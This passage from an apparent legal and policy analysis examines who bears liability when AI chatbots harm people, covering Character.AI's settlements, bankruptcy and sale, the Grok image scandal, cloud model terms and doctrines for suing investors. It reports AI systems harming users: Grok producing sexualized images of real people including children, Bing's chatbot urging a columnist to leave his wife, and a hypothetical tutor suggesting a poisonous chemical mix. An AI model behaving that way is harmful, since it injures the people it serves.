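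Google said after a ruling in the case that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed the app. In court it argued that it could not be liable for a product it did not make or distribute, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to helping it commit a wrong. In May 2025 the court let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims against Google.

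Those claims never went to trial. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with the families in all four states. They did not disclose the terms, and no defendant admitted liability. The settlement therefore isn't a finding that Google did anything wrong, although the families' lawyers did get Google to negotiate. Google's share of the payment is unknown. Character.AI's insurers covered some of the cost, since Rijo found that insurers paid reimbursements for certain legal settlements into the company's main bank account.

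The settlements also ended the families' chance to put Google's internal documents before a jury. Emails from 2021 to 2024 might show whether anyone at Google saw the startup as a way to test a risky product outside the company. Without them, both the allegation about Google's purpose and Google's innocent explanation remain unproven.

The private settlements did not bind the states. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*, filed in January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued the company, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, alleging that the app had harmed children. Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Both cases put the burden on a company that had already lost its founders, and Kentucky's also puts it on the founders personally.

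### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself under court supervision. The company blamed the high cost of its technology and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by Character.AI's own account, its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, about half its average monthly spending on computing in 2025. The company had tried to save money by no longer building its own foundation models and adapting freely available ones instead.

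Lawsuits made it harder to find a buyer or investor to rescue Character.AI. From August 2025 an investment bank approached about 28 candidates and got one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a banker's later declaration, which said the candidates liked the product but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The banker was asking the court to approve a quick auction and so had a reason to stress how hard the search had been, but the account is plausible because anyone who bought the company's shares would also have taken on its lawsuits.

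Google's deal may have contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy. Siegler (2026) argues in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Google "gutted the company" by taking Shazeer and other top people, but accepts that the harm to users began earlier. Losing its best researchers may well have pushed Character.AI toward other companies' models. But Adams said the company had struggled with profitability "at all times", so it might have failed under its founders too. The payout to shareholders is easier to connect to the bankruptcy than the loss of staff, because even a small part of that money would have kept the company going for years.

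Shazeer has since left Google for OpenAI. Google had paid mainly to hire him, but he stayed less than two years. The claims against Character.AI continued after he left.

### What creditors can expect

Character.AI reported debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. That total may leave out most of the cost of pending lawsuits, because nobody knows what a claim is worth until a court or a settlement sets its value. The company's list of 20 largest unsecured creditors included Kentucky and Pennsylvania.

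US bankruptcy law pays creditors in a set order. Lenders with collateral come first, up to the collateral's value. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including lawyers' fees and bills the company runs up after filing, followed by certain wages and taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors share whatever is left in proportion to what the company owes them. This group includes people with injury claims, along with landlords and software suppliers. In a liquidation, a state's claim for a penalty generally ranks below theirs if the penalty is meant to punish and does not compensate anyone for a loss.

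Google gave up its convertible note in 2024, so it cannot claim repayment of that loan. If Character.AI filed for bankruptcy while owing Google money for cloud services, Google would normally rank as an ordinary unsecured creditor for bills from before the filing. It would then draw on the same funds as any injured user who still had a claim.

Character.AI was not clearly judgment-proof when it filed for bankruptcy, though one very large verdict could have made it so. Its cash in the bank, the $12.5 million that Disney had yet to pay for a license and the $24.7 million in cash from the sale of the app would total about $97 million, before subtracting the company's losses since October and the cost of the case. If $60 million reached the unsecured creditors, and they were owed $50 million in ordinary bills and $100 million in proven claims from injured users, each would get 40 cents on the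 dollar, unless insurance paid some of the injury claims. With few new injury claims, creditors might get most of what they are owed.

The bankruptcy filing also makes it harder for people who have not yet sued. It froze most lawsuits against the company, and anyone with a claim generally has to register it with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Character.AI has had about 163 million users and told the court that it did not regard them as creditors who must receive notice. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, reports that the company planned to inform them through its blog and app. A parent who deleted the app after a child came to harm might never see that notice.

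The freeze normally protects only the bankrupt company. People who did not settle could still sue Shazeer, De Freitas and Google, but they would have to prove that each was individually liable.

### Disney and the sale of the app

Disney's offer closely resembled the Google deal. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual license to some of Character.AI's technology and had paid $7.5 million of it before the bankruptcy. In September 2026, Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer. Of Character.AI's 86 full-time employees at the end of September, 66 had accepted jobs at Disney by mid-October. Character.AI had 18 employees left, including six on its platform safety team, and expected only eight to stay through the bankruptcy case.

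The difference in price between the two licenses suggests that Google paid mostly for people and for investors' consent. The comparison is imperfect because, by the time Disney bought its license, the technology was two years older and its owner was bankrupt.

Disney's offer was also the opening bid in a court-supervised auction. Under *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the court approved in November, Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. In such a sale, creditors collect from the sale proceeds and generally cannot pursue the buyer for the old company's debts. This protection may explain why bidders came forward for an app that almost nobody had wanted a few months earlier. It can also help creditors, because a buyer will usually pay more for an app without its lawsuits.

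On December 2 the company announced the winners. Disney won its license, together with some of the company's legal claims, which the announcement did not identify. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that the buyer was formed in November 2026 and is wholly owned by an investment fund, Octave Fund I. Investors routinely set up a new company for such purchases, but this means that a child harmed on the app in 2027 will have a claim against a company with almost no history, and limited liability will ordinarily protect the fund that owns it.

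State officials tried to attach conditions to the sale. On October 14 a coalition of 40 attorneys general, who enforce consumer law for their states and the District of Columbia, filed a notice with the court. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that Character.AI had restricted minors' access voluntarily, and that the states feared a buyer could reverse this. They asked for nine measures, several of which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining notice of interest*, lists:

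- age checks that do not rely only on the birthdate a user types in
- removal of characters that pose as licensed professionals
- consent before the company processes sensitive data
- limits on using chats for advertising or for training models
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale.

The notice reserved the states' right to object later but did not itself block anything. By December a coalition of 42 attorneys general had objected, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). They argued that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises. The objection concerned chats from about 21 million US accounts, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that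 the buyer would not receive any accounts or data of users under 18.

As of December 5, 2026, the sales needed Judge Brendan Shannon's approval, and he had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. The company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

### Whether the deal displaced responsibility

Responsibility depends on when the harm happened. At the time of Sewell's death, Character.AI had the most direct control, since it designed the characters and decided who could use them, and it also had to answer for the death. Google supplied chips and allegedly knew the dangers of such chatbots from its own work on LaMDA, but there is no public evidence that it directed the app's design or safety rules. Google also joined the settlement, so the families did not have to rely on Character.AI alone.

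The evidence that the deal shifted responsibility is stronger for people harmed after August 2024 and those harmed earlier who had not settled. By then the founders and investors had taken most of the value out of the company, and Google had the license and the researchers. The duty to compensate users stayed with a business that lost money every month. The problem was mainly a lack of money for compensation, because Character.AI's remaining managers still controlled the app and were answerable for a product they could change, as they did when they restricted minors' use.

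No public document shows that Google or the founders arranged the deal to leave injured users with a poorer defendant, and Garcia had not yet sued when they signed it. But the payout left less money in the company for later claims, whether or not anyone intended that, and neither the license nor the hiring required the shareholders to leave so little.

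## Separate brands and resold models

If the bankruptcy court approves the sale of Character.AI, the app will keep its name and users may notice nothing, but a different company will be responsible for what it does from then on. A company can also change its name and keep its responsibilities. On April 1, 2025, Twitter International Unlimited Company, the Irish company responsible for EU users' data on X, changed its name to X Internet Unlimited Company but kept its debts and legal duties. Ireland's Data Protection Commission noted the change when it opened an inquiry into whether the company had lawfully used public posts to train the Grok chatbot.

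A brand is a name that customers recognize, while a legal entity is a person or company that others can sue, fine or hold to a contract. A new brand may change whom users blame, but it does not move liability by itself. Liability can move through, for example, a sale of the business, a contract, or a law that treats anyone who sells a product under their own name as its maker.

### A partner's model under another name

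In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, using a new model that OpenAI had trained and that Microsoft later identified as GPT-4. Microsoft connected the model to search results, wrote its standing instructions and decided who could use it. During a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and told Roose to leave his wife.

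Microsoft's name was on the product, and Microsoft got most of the criticism. It was also able to respond within days by limiting each conversation to five questions, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model. The limit made the strange answers much rarer without requiring OpenAI to retrain the model, though it did not fix the model itself.

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching the model without more training. If so, Microsoft controlled the release, knew of the danger, had more money than OpenAI and also took the blame. Using another company's model did not shift responsibility away from Microsoft.

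Apple's deal with Google is harder to judge. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year arrangement covering Siri, Apple's voice assistant. According to their joint statement (Google, 2026), the next Apple Foundation Models, which run Apple's AI features, will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The companies did not disclose the price, but TechBriefly's *Apple chose Google Gemini for Siri* (2026) cites earlier estimates of about $1 billion. It also cites a source who said the deal was not exclusive. Apple had also tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic.

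*Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri, which Apple presented in June, runs on a custom Gemini model and Nvidia chips. Apple's executives denied that it was simply Gemini with a new label, and *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) draws the same distinction. In the executives' interview with reporters, summarized in MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that no code from the Gemini app runs on iPhones and that Google Assistant contributes "zero" to Siri. Siri also does not use the systems on which Google runs models for its own customers.

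Those facts matter for privacy, but they do little to explain why Siri gives a particular answer. Google's training may account for much of what the model gets right or wrong, regardless of what code runs on the phone.

Both companies' public statements have focused on privacy. They promised that Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling requests on servers without storing them. Federighi added that Apple cannot read the requests and that outside researchers can check this. According to AppleInsider's *Google confirms that it won't get Apple user data*, Google has confirmed that its technology will run within that system and under Apple's rules. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports that Apple gave similar assurances in June. The joint statement does not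 say who tests Siri for dangerous answers, who would correct one, or who would pay if one hurt someone.

These privacy terms probably make faults harder to find. If nobody stores the requests, neither company can search them for a pattern of bad answers. Google might not learn of a fault in Gemini until Apple passed on complaints. Testing before release could catch some of these faults.

If Siri told users the wrong dose of a common painkiller, they would naturally blame Apple, which could block questions about doses or switch the feature off. If the mistake came from Gemini's training, Apple might need Google's help for a lasting repair, because the joint statement leaves open whether Apple may retrain the model itself. Olson (2026) warns in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google would have less leverage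 over a repair if Apple could switch to another lab. Apple could easily pay damages to an injured user, but it might be held responsible for a fault that it could neither see nor fully fix.

### Renting a model through a cloud company

An app company that rents a model through a cloud marketplace deals with at least two sets of terms. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI all offer models from several labs, and the lab is often the seller, as Anthropic generally is. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists AI21 Labs as the seller of AI21's models and requires customers to agree to the seller's terms. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes an AWS clause that classes outside models as "Third-Party Content".

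AWS's May service terms (AWS, 2026) make customers responsible for using AI services, including other companies' models, in line with the law and AWS's Responsible AI Policy. The model developer's usage policy also applies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated tools may look for breaches of either company's rules. The same document makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for the content it generates.

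AWS normally keeps its staff away from customers' data, but it stores inputs and outputs for certain models, including OpenAI's, to detect abuse. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to AWS's terms on transferring data to Anthropic for abuse detection. A lab may therefore learn something about how people misuse its model on another company's servers.

If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or an important term of the contract, it can ask the customer to remove the content. After two business days, AWS may remove the content itself or, if it can't, suspend the service. It does not have to wait if the content is illegal.

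The contracts also include indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs or damages. The best-known ones concern copyright. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the output if they had used the built-in content filters. Two months later it extended the promise to OpenAI models on its cloud. Google announced a similar indemnity in October 2023, and Anthropic's took effect in January 2024.

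A copyright indemnity shifts the cost of claims toward the company that chose the training data, which makes sense because customers cannot inspect those data. The same reasoning could support an indemnity for injuries caused by faults that only the lab could have prevented, but these promises did not cover such injuries. Microsoft's condition gives customers a reason to keep the filters on. AWS also offers an indemnity for generative AI, but ConductAtlas quotes an exclusion for output that infringes someone's rights because of material the customer supplied.

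These terms leave gaps when someone is injured. Suppose the company behind Mina, the homework tutor, rents Heron through Bedrock. A 12-year-old asks for a science fair project, and Mina recommends mixing two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when combined. The child is hospitalized, and the family sues for $5 million.

The monitoring might not have caught the answer, because abuse detection is mainly meant to catch people who misuse a model, and the child asked an ordinary question that broke no usage policy. If AWS does not store conversations with Heron, the app company's logs may be the only record. The app company could instruct Mina that same day to stop suggesting experiments with chemicals, and AWS could stop offering Heron. But only the lab could train the model not to give the dangerous advice, and the lab might not know about the accident unless someone reported it.

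Once the family sues, the app company will want others to share the cost. AWS can point to its statement that customers are responsible for the content they generate. An intellectual property indemnity does not cover the claim, because the family is not suing over copyright. The lab's obligations depend on its own terms, and a promise limited to copyright would not cover the claim either.

The app company could fare worse if AWS offered Heron only as a preview. AWS provides previews "as is" and limits its total liability to what the customer paid for that service in the twelve months before the claim. If the app company paid $40,000 in that period, it could recover at most that amount from AWS toward a $5 million judgment. The limit also covers AWS's licensors, which might include the lab.

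The family did not sign any of these contracts. The contracts' disclaimers and caps divide losses among the companies and do not normally stop an injured outsider from suing the lab or AWS directly. But without separate grounds to sue them, the family has to rely on the app company, whose suppliers have agreed to pay very little.

### Sister companies: X, xAI and SpaceX

Separate companies can also have the same owner. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded the AI lab xAI in 2023. In 2025 xAI bought X and took on its $12 billion of debt. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes X as a subsidiary of xAI in early January 2026. xAI made the Grok model that ran on X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, was still separate at the time.

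SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX went public on June 12 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Its *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, groups Grok, X and the data centers that run them into one "AI segment".

SpaceX bought xAI through a triangular merger, in which the buyer sets up a new subsidiary to merge with the target and the target's shareholders receive the buyer's shares (here, 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share). The target becomes a subsidiary and keeps its own contracts, debts and legal liabilities. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the deal, that this helps to protect SpaceX from investigations and lawsuits involving X. TaxProf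 Blog's *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) cautioned that early accounts of the structure were indirect because the deal was private, but the later prospectus describes X.AI Holdings as a separate company.

Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer interviewed by Reuters, said that protecting shareholders from liability is "a key reason" to buy a business through a subsidiary. Lawyers told Reuters that buyers commonly use this structure. The merger also had ordinary financial advantages. Shareholders of xAI could defer tax on the SpaceX shares they received, and xAI did not have to repay its bonds early. Limiting liability was probably a known benefit, but no public evidence shows that anyone chose the structure because of Grok's victims.

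One set of xAI bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar before news of the merger to 113.5 cents afterwards, because investors thought money from SpaceX, xAI's parent company, made repayment more likely. SpaceX may well also choose to help xAI pay when injured people win damages. That help would be voluntary, which matters most if xAI runs short of money, because SpaceX could then let it fail.

### The Grok image scandal

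In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found they could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress the person in it. Grok did this with photos of children as well as adults. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

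Regulators in several countries acted within weeks, and they did not all pursue the same company.

| Authority | Action in early 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporary blocks in January | The Grok tool |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Investigation opened January 12 | X's Irish company |
| European Commission | Investigation opened January 26 | X |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator | Investigation opened February 3 | X and xAI |
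| Irish Data Protection Commission | Inquiry announced February 17 | X's Irish company |

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok over a single weekend. A government can block a tool without settling which company in the group is responsible for it. French authorities later raided X's Paris offices, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*.

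Ofcom (2026) contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain what it was doing to protect users. X then changed Grok. Ofcom welcomed the change on January 15 but kept its investigation open. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, describes reports that the change applied to Grok's public posts on X but not to the separate Grok assistant inside X. According to other reports, people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of January 15. The Grok brand covered several products, and changing one did not fix the others.

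In the UK, responsibility depended heavily on where someone used Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photo and asks Grok for a sexualized version. If Grok posts the result on X, X must assess the risk, limit the spread of illegal images and take them down quickly. If he uses the standalone Grok service and keeps the image to himself, Ofcom generally can't investigate how Grok made the image, even if the image is illegal. Ofcom could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

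A single company running both services would have had the same gap, because the Act sorts services by what they let people do, and private conversations with a chatbot mostly fall outside it. The user could still be liable, because from February 6 it was a crime in the UK to create or request such an image.

Data protection law came closer to covering the model itself. The ICO's investigation of X and xAI covers both the development and use of Grok, including whether the companies had adequate safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's (2026) inquiry is narrower, examining how X's Irish company handled personal data when people made and published these images with Grok on X.

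In the EU, the main dispute is over how much of Grok counts as part of X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. None of the three annual reports X has published under this law assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. If X could leave Grok out because another company in the group makes it, platforms could avoid the duty by moving risky features into sister companies. The Commission has not yet decided. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026.

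Ofcom's case is also unfinished. In October, Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X had put behind age checks, and X fixed the problem. When it narrowed the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision on illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

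X's Irish company has to answer to Ofcom for images that xAI's model produced. The legal boundary between the two companies did not prevent them from fixing the problem, because X could restrict the Grok account, as it did in January, and both companies answered to the same owner, who could order either one to act. The boundary is more likely to matter when someone has to pay.

SpaceX is not fully protected from that. Its prospectus, as quoted by the Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua, discloses that SpaceX and some of its subsidiaries are defendants in numerous lawsuits over Grok's image features. Being sued does not make SpaceX liable, and it has promised to defend itself vigorously. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that the filing shows more than $500 million set aside for possible litigation losses. If that money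 is available for these claims, successful plaintiffs have a good chance of getting paid, whichever company in the group loses.

SpaceX also warned investors that regulators might respond to the images by cutting off its access to some markets. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether SpaceX as a whole or only xAI would lose access. SpaceX had some reason to worry about the whole group, because in August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, over alleged violations by X. At the time, SpaceX did not own X and was connected to it only through Musk.

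## How courts decide whether a backer is liable

Brazil's freeze on Starlink's assets was unusual. US courts don't normally make one company pay for another's wrongs just because the two share an owner or one has invested in the other. Someone injured by a lab's model has five main grounds for suing the lab's backer.

| Ground for suing the backer | What usually defeats it | Deal it might fit |
|---|---|---|
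| Veil piercing | The owner did not misuse the company | SpaceX's ownership of xAI |
| The backer's own acts | The backer only watched over its investment | A backer whose engineers help to train or test the lab's model |
| Supplying a component | The part was sound and the backer did not help to build it in | Google's alleged supply of technology to Character.AI |
| Aiding and abetting | The backer did not know of the wrong, or provided only routine services | Custom computing for a lab whose model the backer knows to be dangerous |
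| Selling under its own name | The backer did not sell the product as its own | Microsoft's Bing chatbot |

Rulings on these grounds mean different things at different stages of a case. Early in a US lawsuit, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the claims. The judge then assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. After both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, a defendant can ask for summary judgment, which the judge refuses if the evidence would allow a reasonable jury to find for the plaintiff. Only a trial settles what happened. The most detailed ruling on a backer's liability for a chatbot, in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI and Google, came at the dismissal stage.

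### Veil piercing

Veil piercing makes an owner pay because it misused its company. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's test in its May 2025 ruling on Garcia's case. The owner must have dominated the company so thoroughly that the company had no real existence of its own, and must have used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, injuring the plaintiff as a result. Owning all the shares is not enough. Other states word the test differently, and many also consider whether the owners gave the company far too little money for the risks it was taking.

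Garcia used this argument against Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, not against Google. Both men lived outside Florida, and Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules gave a Florida court no power over them. Her lawyers argued instead that the founders and the company were in effect the same. They alleged that the two men had personally written much of the model's code, formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, and then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company".

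Judge Anne Conway kept the founders in the case for the time being. They had not filed sworn statements disputing Garcia's argument, and she gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence before they could ask again to be dismissed. She did not find that they had misused the company.

Veil piercing would be hard to use against a minority backer. Amazon cannot vote for Anthropic's directors, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that Amazon dominates the company. Veil piercing is a more plausible claim against SpaceX because it owns xAI outright, but a plaintiff would still have to prove misuse, for example that SpaceX had moved money out of xAI to keep it from injured people.

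Judge Conway cited an older case in which a federal court in Florida found that a parent had completely dominated its subsidiary where the parent's payments were essentially meant to cover the subsidiary's bills as they came due. By that reasoning, SpaceX's financial support for xAI could count as a sign of domination. But a parent that pays its subsidiary's debts has hardly used the subsidiary to cheat creditors.

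### The backer's own acts

A backer can be liable for its own conduct even if its stake is small. In *Bestfoods*, the leading US case, the government sought money from CPC International to clean up waste at a chemical plant run by a company CPC had owned. A federal statute required anyone who had operated a polluting plant to pay toward its cleanup.

The US Supreme Court held that CPC was liable for its own acts only if it had operated the plant, and that controlling the subsidiary did not count as operating the plant. A parent can monitor results, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator, because owners normally do these things. Courts also presume that someone who holds posts at both companies is acting for the subsidiary when doing its work. But CPC's environmental manager held no post at the subsidiary, so he could only have been acting for CPC, and he had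 played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. The court sent the case back for a closer look at what he had done.

*Bestfoods* interprets a pollution statute, so it does not directly govern injuries from chatbots, which fall mostly under state tort law, but its distinction carries over well. A backer's finance director who reviews the lab's budget is doing an investor's job. If an engineer on the backer's payroll helps fine-tune Heron, the imaginary model, the backer is working on the product itself, much as CPC's manager worked on the plant's waste.

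In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the backer owed a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused the injury. The duty is often hard to prove, because US law does not generally require one company to protect the public from another. But in many states, a company that volunteers to do a safety task for another and does it carelessly can be liable to outsiders. The outsider must show that the carelessness increased the danger, that someone's reliance on the work led to the harm, or that the task was part of a duty the other company already owed to the outsider.

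Suppose the backer agrees to test whether Heron encourages children to diet dangerously, and then skips half the tests. If the lab releases Heron because it trusts the results, an injured child's family has a reasonable claim against the backer. The claim would be much weaker if the backer only had a contractual right to see the lab's own test results and never asked for them.

English courts also look at what a parent company did, but they count more kinds of involvement. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the local company that ran a copper mine and its UK parent, Vedanta Resources, over pollution from the mine. The UK Supreme Court let the claim against Vedanta go ahead in England. Lord Briggs explained that the ordinary law of negligence applies to parent companies. Whether Vedanta owed the villagers a duty depended on how far it had taken over, supervised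 or advised on the running of the mine. A parent might also owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries but failed to do so. Vedanta had published a report about its oversight of environmental standards at its mines.

*Vedanta*, like the Garcia ruling, decided only that the claim was arguable, and the parties settled in 2021 without an admission of liability. That year the UK Supreme Court took the same approach in a case against Shell over oil spills in Nigeria. It added that controlling a company is different from managing part of its work. A subsidiary can keep formal control of an activity while people from its parent manage it in practice.

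This reasoning could apply to a minority backer, since it depends on ordinary negligence, not majority ownership. If a backer advertised that it had reviewed the safety of every model on its cloud, an English court might well ask whether it had done so. A US court following *Bestfoods* would be more likely to see a general safety policy as normal behavior for an investor. Under either approach, a backer that is closely involved in safety work takes on more legal risk than one that stays away.

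### Supplying a component

Google told the court in Garcia's case that it had not made or distributed Character.AI. But product liability can extend beyond the company that assembled the finished product. It is also often strict, so the plaintiff must prove that a defect caused harm, but not that the defendant was careless.

Judge Conway first had to decide whether the app was a product, since courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not so far as they arose from ideas expressed in the app. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all the claims, but Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. Google would have escaped at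 least the product claims if she had ruled that the app was not a product at all or that the First Amendment barred all the claims.

Under Florida law, the supplier of a part can be liable if the part itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier takes a substantial role in building the part into the finished product in a way that makes the product defective.

Google objected that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in the app. Judge Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a part if Character.AI had only used technology similar to that behind LaMDA, Google's early chatbot model, because Google had already made that technology public. The judge compared this to a case about a generic drug whose manufacturer had copied another company's label. The company that wrote the label had not supplied a component of the generic drug.

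But Garcia also claimed that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, and that without the chips in Google's cloud, the app "wouldn't be a product". Judge Conway held that this "considerable level of involvement", if true, supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She contrasted it with a case about a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That company's role was not substantial enough, because most parts are designed to work inside a finished product.

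The allegation about technology seems stronger than the one about chips. Garcia's main complaint about the model was that it made characters seem too human, which renting out chips does not do. Renting out chips also does not obviously amount to helping a customer integrate a Google model. If the case had continued, Garcia would have needed documents or witnesses to show what technology Google had handed over.

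In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, says he thinks the ruling could do a great deal of damage. He reads it as suggesting that any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for harm from their products. Model makers might then stop offering their models to outside developers and sell only their own apps, which would concentrate the industry further. Goldman notes that he is not a specialist in product liability and is unsure how much of the court's reasoning is new.

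His concern is fair, but the component rule is narrower than he suggests. If the company behind Mina, the imaginary homework tutor, wrote a careless system prompt, the rule should not make Heron's lab pay for it. The lab could have to pay for a fault in Heron's training, which it is best able to fix.

Goldman's objection is strongest when a court treats an ordinary feature of a model as a defect. Sounding human, for example, is useful in a language tutor but may be dangerous in a companion app for lonely teenagers. A lab that sells to thousands of developers can't easily check how each one will use that feature.

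### Aiding and abetting

A backer can also be liable for knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. The plaintiff must prove that the other party committed the wrong, that the backer knew about it, and that the backer gave substantial assistance.

Florida law requires actual knowledge, so a backer is not liable merely because it should have known or ignored warning signs. Plaintiffs rarely have a document in which a defendant admits what it knew, but they can use circumstantial evidence. For example, Judge Conway cited a case in which a Wells Fargo fraud investigator had allegedly examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that the activity was unusual. An appeals court held that such allegations could support an inference that the bank knew about the fraud.

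Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed dangers in LaMDA, the model on which she said the founders had built Character.AI. Judge Conway held that this allegation, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character.AI was a defective product. She also rejected Google's argument that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong. The seller of a defective product may be liable without knowing of the defect, but a plaintiff can still prove that a company that helped the seller did know.

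Google's best precedent on assistance was *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 US Supreme Court decision. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Court rejected the claim, partly because the platforms had treated the group's members like any other users. Judge Conway thought Google's cloud services for Character.AI were different because, according to the complaint, they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had adapted them to Character.AI's needs.

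Either finding might not have survived a fuller look at the evidence. Goldman points out that the judge could not yet consider anything Google or Character.AI had done to fix the problems after 2021. If Google believed these fixes had dealt with the danger, it lacked the knowledge that the claim requires. Knowing that LaMDA had certain risks in 2021 is also different from knowing that another company's app was defective in 2023. Large cloud customers often get custom terms, so a supplier might show that its help to Character.AI was routine for a customer of that size.

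The January 2026 settlement ended the case before Garcia had to prove any of this, and no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning. Other courts do not have to follow it, although lawyers suing other backers can cite it.

This ground would suit a claim against a backer that saw Heron fail its safety tests, supplied custom computing for the launch anyway, and pressed the lab to go ahead, but not one against an investor that bought shares and never saw the results.

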